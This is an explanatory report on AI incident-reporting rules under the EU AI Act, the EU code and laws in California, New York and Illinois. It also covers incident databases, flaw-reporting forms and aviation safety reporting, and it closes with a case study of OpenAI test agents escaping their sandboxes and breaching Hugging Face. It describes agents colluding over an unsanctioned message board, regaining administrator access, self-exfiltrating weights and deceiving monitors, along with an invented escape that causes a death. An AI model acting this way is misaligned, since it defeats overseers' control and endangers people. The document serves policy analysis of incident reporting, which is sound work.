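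Some providers have fewer incidents to report under Article 73 because they already report incidents under other laws. Makers of medical devices, and providers of high-risk systems with equivalent reporting duties under other laws, need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. For example, a bank reports a major computer failure under financial law, but would also have to report under the AI Act if its software approved loans in a discriminatory way, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

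After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation of the causes. Tallis can repair its scoring rules overnight, but it has to inform the authority first. It should also keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

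The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the Commission appears not to have published it. The delay matters little for now, because Article 73 applies to almost nothing before December 2027.

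The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that incident reports should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers, and to some extent users, accountable for their systems. These aims can conflict, because early warning works best if companies report before they are sure, but a company that expects blame has reason to wait until it is sure.

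### Commitment 9 of the EU code

Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the code sets the number of days for developers that sign the code.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
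|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of the model's weights | 5 days |
| a person's death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can run it. The code covers both theft by a person and "self-exfiltration", in which the model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

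A developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report a damaged power grid. A likely reason is that a failing grid or a stolen model can go on causing harm, which a quick warning may limit. It can also take longer to establish why a person died.

The reporting period begins when a developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident. Reading about a blackout in the newspaper does not start the period unless the developer also has good reason to suspect that its model played a part. This could give companies an incentive not to investigate, so the code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and downstream companies how to report problems to them.

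The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is open to challenge, because the Act's list of harms does not include such breaches and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could therefore argue that the theft of its model is not a serious incident unless it leads to a death or another listed harm. This is probably the weaker reading, since the drafters set a deadline for such breaches and presumably expected reports of them, but the question is open. Commentators already disagree about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required a report, while Hennis (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

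### What the first report needs

The code lists nine items of information and requires seven of them in the first report. An invented incident at Harrow, the developer of the model behind Tallis's tool, shows what these items are for. An AI agent working in-house copies the model's weights to a rented server. The copy breaks into a warehouse's computers to get more processing power, a robotic crane fails, and a worker dies.

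| Item | Harrow's entry |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 27 February to 1 March, start time approximate |
| Harm and victims | one warehouse worker dead |
| Chain of events | the agent copied the weights out, the copy broke into the warehouse's computers, and the crane's control software crashed |
| Model | Harrow 5 |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | the agent's log and the rented server's records |
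| Response | Harrow has shut down the server and paused its in-house agents |
| Advice for the authorities | warn other warehouses that use the same crane software |

With these facts, officials can judge how urgent the matter is, warn others and secure evidence. The explanation of why the agent copied itself can come later, in the eighth item, the root cause analysis, which covers the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the harm, and the safeguards that failed. The ninth item is any related pattern Harrow has found in its monitoring, such as earlier near misses.

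A root cause analysis can take weeks. Harrow might have to repeat the agent's task hundreds of times to find out what sets off the behaviour, and other warehouses would remain exposed if Harrow waited for the result before reporting. A hasty explanation could also mislead other developers. If Harrow wrongly blamed a faulty permission setting in a report on the fifth day, they might check their settings and overlook a fault in how they train their models.

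Harrow can't leave the chain of events until later in the same way, partly because the code's introduction warns that the relevant information is often scattered and that companies may overwrite it before they learn of the incident. If Harrow doesn't know something yet, it notes the gap in its report. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission issued a form based on the code's list on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

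Until the incident is resolved, Harrow must update its report at least every four weeks, which would mean about 13 updates for an incident that stayed open for a year. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. "Resolved" means Harrow has put right the harm, if possible, and has dealt with the related systemic risks. Harrow largely judges this for itself, so the final report has no fixed calendar deadline. Harrow must keep its records for five years from the incident or from the date of each document, whichever is later.

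Other EU rules also divide reporting into stages. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident, and then a fuller notification, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026). A company can meet such a short deadline only if the first notice has to contain very little information.

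### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same four in nearly the same words. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of incident | Reportable | Not reportable under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury | thieves use a stolen model to disable a factory's safety system, and a worker breaks an arm | thieves steal the model and nobody gets hurt |
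| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality | a model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and causes $2 billion in damage | the same attack causes $200 million in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Harrow's escaped model and the crane | engineers delete the escaped copy before it does anything |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | an agent falsifies its log during ordinary work to hide an attempt to copy its weights | an agent lies in a test designed to find out whether it would lie |

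The injury in the first and third kinds need not be serious, so a broken finger would be enough. The second kind depends on the threshold for catastrophic risk, which in all three states is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Illinois statute sets the figure at $1 billion, although Capitol News Illinois (2026) gives it as $1 million. A smaller loss might still qualify if a court read "harm" to include partial harm from a risk that could have been catastrophic, but that reading seems strained.

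None of the three laws defines "loss of control". A model that copies itself to another company's server is a clear case. It is less clear whether a user has lost control when an agent misunderstands an instruction and switches off a ventilation system, since this could also be called a malfunction. The distinction would make no difference under the EU's definition, because a malfunction is enough.

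Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm, so it is the laws' main source of early warning. It counts only if the model deceives its own developer, not a customer, and does so to defeat the developer's controls. Deception in a test designed to elicit it is excepted, so developers don't have to report the results of their own safety research. But if an agent deceives its monitors during a test of its coding skill, the exception should not apply, because that test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The developer must then decide whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which gives the developer considerable discretion.

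### State deadlines and recipients

California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't define "discovering". New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours but describe the starting point differently.

The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points for the reporting period: when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A reasonable belief normally comes before a firm determination, so the second starting point would be almost pointless if developers could choose the later one, as some might claim. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief, so a developer there can't gain time by delaying its official determination.

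All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This notice goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. The laws don't say clearly whether the 24-hour notice replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would send both.

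For ordinary reports, Cal OES runs an online portal for developers and the public. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and a new office called DIGIT will receive the reports. In Illinois, developers must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. All three states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

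The states require much less than the EU code does. A report in California or New York gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved in-house use of the model. Illinois omits the last item from the developer's duty but includes it in the reporting form. Harrow could comply without describing its response or advising the authorities on theirs. This is reasonable for a report due within 72 hours, but none of the states requires anything more afterwards; a developer that learns new facts "may" amend its report. Illinois and California could therefore receive a short notice of a death and never learn the cause, unless they asked or another law entitled them to know. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows New York's office to close this gap by adopting rules on information after an incident.

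### Exemptions from public-records law

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from the public's usual right to request copies of state agency documents. Counsel Stack reproduces the section of California's code that contains the exemption. In New York, the exemption still applies after the office passes a report to another public body. Illinois also exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted reports.

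Despite the exemptions, California and Illinois can send a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer can also publish its own report. The family of the dead warehouse worker could not get Harrow's report by asking Cal OES, but they could sue Harrow and ask the court to order disclosure. That might be slow and expensive, as the newspapers found when they sought ChatGPT's logs.

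As with model cards, the case for secrecy is strongest while a weakness is unfixed, so it hardly justifies exempting the whole report indefinitely. The states could have chosen to release each report once the danger had passed, removing only the sensitive parts. Instead, the public will get anonymised yearly summaries.

In the EU, the AI Office must treat reports under the code as confidential. But when a high-risk system infringes fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. An equality commission would therefore hear about Tallis's fault even if no applicant had complained.

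### One death and its deadlines

Suppose Harrow sells its model in the EU and all three states. At 09:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, it discovers that the model has escaped. It also sees that the escaped copy broke into the warehouse where a worker has just died, and suspects a connection. At 09:00 on 5 March, its engineers confirm that the break-in made the crane fail.

| Duty | First report due | If only the confirmation on 5 March starts the clock |
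|---|---|---|
| 24-hour notice in each state, if people are still in imminent danger | 2 March, 09:00 | no change if the danger was clear on 1 March |
| New York, 72 hours | 4 March, 09:00 | 8 March, 09:00 |
| Illinois, 72 hours, to two recipients | 4 March, 09:00 | 8 March, 09:00 |
| EU code, escape and break-in, 5 days | 6 March | no change, because Harrow knew of the escape on 1 March |
| EU code, death, 10 days | 11 March | 15 March |
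| California, 15 days | 16 March | 20 March |

The later dates are risky for Harrow in most of these places. The Illinois deadline runs from a reasonable belief, which Harrow probably had on 1 March, when it knew about both the break-in and the death. The same is true in New York, even though Harrow made its formal determination on 5 March. Under the EU code, the deadline runs from a suspicion with "reasonable likelihood", so 11 March is the safer date for the death. The case for a later date is strongest in California, where Harrow could argue that it had not discovered a loss of control "causing death" until it knew the cause.

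The 24-hour rule applies only when others are in danger, so a past death doesn't trigger it. If Harrow had shut down the only copy by 09:00 and was sure of it, it would not have to give this notice. If there might be a second copy, Harrow should call the police or another suitable authority by the next morning.

The two EU deadlines concern the same incident, so it would be sensible for Harrow to meet both with a single report by 6 March, a Saturday. If the copy had also permanently disabled a power station, the report would have been due on 3 March. Article 73 would add no reporting duty, since its duties for high-risk systems will not yet apply.

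After that, only the EU code requires anything further, so Harrow's duties to the three states could end in March. If Harrow reports on 6 March, its updates under the EU code are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July, and Harrow must keep that report until at least July 2032.

### Where to set the threshold

If Harrow had deleted the escaped copy before it reached the warehouse, the danger would have been almost the same, but with nobody hurt, the states would have required a report only if the escape involved certain kinds of deception. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, but it requires information on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident.

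An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published on the State Legislature's website, would have required reports of certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Harrow's escape would probably have qualified even if no one had been injured. The final law uses California's narrower definition.

A high reporting threshold can exclude most incidents, as US data on automated vehicles show. Since 2021, the road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report even minor crashes of self-driving cars. Its first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 130 such crashes. Of these, 108 caused no injuries and only one caused a serious injury. If NHTSA had required reports only for serious injuries, it would have had just one report to learn from about how the cars failed.

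A low reporting threshold can produce far more reports than officials can investigate one by one. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million medical device reports a year, or about 8,000 per working day, partly because manufacturers must report malfunctions that hurt nobody but could cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

AI agents could generate a similarly large number of reports, even though few companies develop frontier models. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a month and tried to deceive a monitor in one task out of 100,000, a duty to report every attempt would produce 100 reports a month. If each report took five hours to read, the state would need about three full-time officials to read them. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be 10,000 reports a month, and the state would need more than 300 officials for this one company.

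A low threshold can also discourage companies from looking for problems. NHTSA's release listed a further 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned that manufacturers' figures were not comparable, because Teslas send crash data to the company automatically while many other manufacturers depend on customers' complaints. A company with good monitoring can therefore look more dangerous than one that collects little data. AI developers face the same incentive, since a better monitor will find more deception for them to report. The EU code partly counteracts this by requiring developers to search for incidents. The state laws require large developers only to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents.

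Setting different deadlines and forms for different incidents could reduce both problems. Developers could report deaths, injuries and escapes individually within days, and send a monthly count of lesser events with a few typical examples. They could also state how many tasks they monitored, so that a company that monitored thoroughly did not look worse than one that barely checked. NHTSA already accepts monthly reports on minor crashes of self-driving cars, and the Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers summarise many routine malfunctions each quarter.

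Regulators can also adjust the threshold after seeing what reports it produces. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes with damage below $1,000, and extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. New York's and Illinois's yearly reports must include any changes to the law that officials recommend. California's yearly review of its definitions covers which models and developers fall under the law, but not what counts as a critical safety incident.

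## How incident reports are pooled and learned from

Officials need to look at many reports together to judge whether a reporting threshold is right. If three hospitals report that Tallis's hiring tool marked down applicants who had taken parental leave, the office that receives the reports has to work through several steps, each requiring different information.

| Step | What the office does | What the report must supply |
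|---|---|---|
| Triage | decides which reports to deal with first | the harm, whether it is continuing, how widely people use the system |
| Merging | links reports about the same event or fault | date, company, product and version |
| Classification | records the type of failure and harm | a plain description that fits the office's categories |
| Investigation | looks for the cause | steps to reproduce the failure, and who holds the logs |
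| Feedback | warns the developer and others who may have the same fault | a contact, and the model the product is built on |
| Publication | lets outsiders learn from the case | an account without personal data or unfixed weaknesses |

If the hospitals leave out the version number, the office can't tell whether they have reported the same fault three times or three separate faults. When it merges the reports, it should link them and keep all three, because the number of hospitals affected helps show how serious the fault is. If the cause turns out to be in Harrow's model and not in Tallis's scoring rules, other companies that build on the model need a warning too.

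### Two public collections

Most public information about AI incidents comes from two collections of news reports. Sean McGregor began work on one of them, the AI Incident Database, in 2018 with a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, editors review it, and people and software classify it. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Several reports can describe one incident, so the number of incidents is much smaller. The editors had numbered incidents up to 1,618 by the end of July, including 148 added since the start of May (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

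The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Software gathers the news articles and writes the summaries and labels. The total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Some of these are doubtful, such as the 10 November entries on Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and on a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years.

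The amount of harm that one entry represents varies in both collections. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for US cases from 2025 that linked chatbots to self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. In the AI Incident Database, they found 12 matching entries that represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because some entries concerned one person and others covered many users or chatbots.

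Both collections also depend on what journalists cover and what editors look for. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search found local events that the international press had largely ignored, but nobody has searched most other countries as thoroughly.

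Self-driving cars are a rare case where the bias can be measured, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in press coverage barely raised the correlation. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes Teslas under human supervision and a few events outside California. Even so, someone with only the press reports would have missed most of the turning points in the official series.

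Press reports are also a poor basis for finding causes. Worth and colleagues point out that incident databases mostly record effects that outsiders can observe, not how the developer built the system. The databases are more useful for showing that a type of harm exists and for setting a minimum for how often it has happened.

### Why a count is not a rate

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. These counts can't show whether AI systems became more dangerous, because people were also using them much more. The table gives an invented example.

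| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | doubled |
| Uses of the system | 10 million | 30 million | tripled |
| Reports per million uses | 10 | 6.7 | down by a third |

If reports rise from 100 to 200 while use of the system triples, each use has become a third less likely to produce a report, but 100 more people have been harmed. An authority therefore needs both the count and the rate. A regulator should use the count to decide how many staff to hire, while the rate is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to use the system.

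Even the rate can mislead if people become more or less likely to report incidents. Suppose that one incident in 10 led to a report in the first year, but only one in 20 in the second, perhaps because journalists had lost interest. The 200 reports in the second year would then represent 4,000 incidents, up from 1,000 the year before, and the true rate would have risen by a third, from 100 to 133 per million uses.

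Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the rate of harm from the amount of use in US conversations where people sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with these harmful responses therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

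These estimates are rough because the researchers had to apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave very differently. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining cases the trend was unclear.

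Companies that test self-driving cars in California must also report their mileage, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate an incident rate. The number of press-reported incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. Few other AI systems have a comparable measure of use. The OECD instead divides incidents by all news about AI, and notes on its website that this share has fallen. But a year with many product launches would lower the share even if just as many people were harmed.

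### A shared form for incidents

If authorities collected the same facts in the same way, they could merge and compare reports much more easily. The OECD has designed a form for this purpose. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a register of product recalls. It keeps ten fields that appear in at least three of the four systems and adds 19 that supply other important details.

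| Group | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | title, description, the AI system's part in it, who is reporting, supporting material | date of first known occurrence, countries, system name and version, developer or deployer |
| Harm | severity, type of harm | amount of harm, whether someone misused the system |
| People and planet | none | groups affected, effects on human rights, OECD principles concerned |
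| Economic setting | none | industry, business function, critical infrastructure, how widely the system was in use |
| Data | none | any link to the training data |
| Model | none | any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | none | the system's task, its level of autonomy |
| Other | none | action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, further information |

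The seven required fields keep the form short enough for a member of the public to complete. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so the form can also record events in which nobody was hurt.

The escaped model that killed a warehouse worker, in the invented case of Harrow, shows what a common form could add. Harrow's report to California might give only the date of the death, 1 March, and leave out the model's name. Its report to the AI Office would name Harrow 5 and give the dates as 27 February to 1 March, so an analyst might not realise that both concerned one event. On the OECD's form, the two reports would look like this:

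| Field | Report to California | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Title (required) | Escaped model causes a death | Fatal crane failure after theft of computing power |
| Who is reporting (required) | Harrow | Harrow |
| Type of harm (required) | physical | physical |
| Date of first known occurrence (optional) | 27 February 2027 | 27 February 2027 |
| System and version (optional) | Harrow 5 | Harrow 5 |
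| Amount of harm (optional) | one death | one death |

Software could now match the reports, but mainly by using the optional fields. If Harrow completed only the required fields, an analyst would have to guess which reports matched from their titles and descriptions. Authorities that adopt the form can make more fields compulsory, ideally starting with the date, system, version and company.

Matching reports on these fields could still wrongly merge two incidents that involved the same model on the same day. A shared event number would prevent this, but the OECD's form doesn't include one. Harrow could put California's reference number under "further information" in its EU report. The two offices could then confirm that they were dealing with the same event without exchanging confidential documents.

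The EU has a similar problem within its own borders. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one is required to combine or publish the reports that national authorities and the AI Office receive.

### Near misses and flaws found by outsiders

A common form can't help with events that nobody has to report. Suppose Tallis's engineers had discovered the parental-leave fault an hour before releasing the update. Tallis would not have had to report it. But another company's hiring tool might have the same fault, and that company's engineers would learn nothing from Tallis's discovery.

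*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes near misses from flaws, which are conditions that might lead to an incident later. Outsiders often find flaws. A researcher might discover a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, and the same prompt often works on several companies' models. Incident-reporting laws place duties on companies, so the researcher does not have to report the flaw and may not know whom to tell.

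In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers had repeatedly asked where to report a flaw that affected several developers. Often the answer was to file a separate report with each developer, using a different form each time. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

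The forms also left out facts that developers need. Most asked only for the model's name or left the details to an open text box. To reproduce a problem, a developer also needs to know the version and whether the user reached the model through the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Only two of the systems asked whether the flaw was already public, which strongly affects how quickly someone must fix it.

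FLARE-AI is the researchers' own open-source form. Its first questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the later questions. Sending abuse material can be a crime, even as evidence, so the form directs people to the proper authorities instead.

Someone who reports a flaw to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through their security programmes has to complete 17 or 18 fields on three forms. FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to every recipient the person selects. The report is machine-readable, so recipients don't have to retype it. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on a server, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

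Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form with real flaws they had found, and the team changed confusing terms and added missing options. But the team hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Developers can also ignore a clear report. FLARE-AI doesn't produce submissions for regulators, so a company can't use it to meet its legal duties.

### What aviation does differently

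In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

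Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to report dangers and mistakes, including their own. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots might not confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

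NASA's system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In 2023 there were more than 100,000 reports and 243 alert notices, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. With roughly one alert for every 400 reports, the system needs many reports of apparently minor events to find the few that call for a warning. NASA interprets the rising numbers as a sign that people trust the system, not that flying has become more dangerous.

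It is much harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because better aircraft, training and navigation have also made flying safer, and nobody can know how the past 50 years would have gone without the reports. Analysts have also had limited time. An older InvestigateWest article found that experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only about 20%.

The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest on legal protection. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. An AI company also fears lawsuits from people its product has harmed, and a regulator can't waive those people's claims. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor argues that companies have not shared incidents as he hoped because a frank account could become evidence against them. He cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and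 Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI incidents than in aviation. A report of a misheard instruction could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a detailed account of an escaped frontier model could come from only a few companies. The lessons may be harder to transfer too, since two airliners have far more in common than a hiring tool and a chatbot. And pilots rarely intend the events they report, whereas many AI incidents are frauds or attacks whose perpetrators have good reason not to report them.

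Wei and Heim conclude from aviation and eight other industries that a system meant for learning should generally be separate from one meant for punishment, because people won't volunteer information to an office that may fine them. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its compulsory rules. For AI, a body with no power to punish could collect reports of near misses while regulators continued to receive reports of serious incidents. Congress would probably also have to limit the use of voluntary reports in court, which people harmed by AI might reasonably oppose.

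McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, which companies are already used to sharing information about. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal incident reporting.

### California's annual summary

Beginning in January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the governor and the legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

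There may be few reports to pool, since the law covers few developers and most of its triggers require injury or catastrophic harm. Suppose Cal OES counts three incidents in one year and six in the next. If the risk had not changed and each of the nine incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in the second year about 25% of the time, so the doubling would be weak evidence that the risk had grown. If the counts were 30 and 60, the chance of 60 or more falling in the second year would be about one in 1,000.

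A year with no reported incidents would be only partly reassuring. If incidents happened independently at an average of three a year, about one year in 20 would still pass without any. Developers might also have missed incidents or decided that they didn't qualify.

With so few cases, officials could learn more from the details of each one than from the number of cases. The most useful facts would be which safeguard failed, how long the failure went unnoticed, who discovered it and what fixed it. But California's basic report doesn't require any of these, and keeping companies anonymous limits what Cal OES can publish. If only three companies could have had a particular incident, even the month and the type of model might reveal which one did.

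Cal OES could still publish the number of reports under each of the law's four headings, including the zeros, and say how many involved in-house use. It could ask developers to volunteer the number of tasks they monitored, so readers could calculate a rate. It could also describe an older incident once the developer had fixed the weakness and agreed to publication.

New York and Illinois will publish yearly summaries too, but adding the three states' figures together could count the same event more than once. If each state reported four incidents, there could have been 12 separate events, or the same four reported three times. Anonymisation removes most of the details that would show which. The states could avoid this by giving each event a number that all three use and publishing a joint total.

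## A test of the three records: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt. Most of what the public knows comes from documents the companies chose to publish. California's frontier law was already in force and OpenAI had signed the EU code, so the case shows how far the existing duties reach.

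### How the break-in happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but all could download software from a shared internal service. The agents discovered they could use this service to leave one another messages, and later to reach the internet.

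Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

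| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving one another notes, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; staff discover the administrator-level break-in and replace the service |
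| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
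| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had therefore stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed work in early July. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

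### No card for the main model

METR estimates that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, and about 95% on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used.

California's SB 53 requires a model card only when a developer releases a model, which does not include sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish a card for the research model in July. Since it never intended to release the model, it might never have had to publish one.

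The public learned about the research model from the incident disclosures instead. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company clarified that it was an internal prototype. The technical report adds that the model was comparable in scale to Sol and that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. These traits help explain the attack, but outsiders learned of them only afterwards. OpenAI removed some details about the model's training from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

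A card for Sol could not have filled the gap, because the agents in the test lacked the filters and standing instructions that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its production set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A card with results for one agent at a time would also have understated the danger. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

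OpenAI's early statements also needed careful reading. On 28 July it said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Both statements can be true, because the later activity did not involve Hugging Face. A customer waiting for Astra would still have wanted to know about that activity, even though the two models had received different final training and Astra would not necessarily behave the same way.

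The only California duty that can apply to an unreleased model is the summary of risks from in-house use. Those summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether Cal OES knew about this model before July.

### Who held the logs

Hugging Face's records covered its own servers. The company counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and used open-source AI models to reconstruct them. It could tell that an AI agent was probably responsible, but not why the agent had targeted its servers. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and message board, which contained the explanation, but had not yet looked for an attack on Hugging Face.

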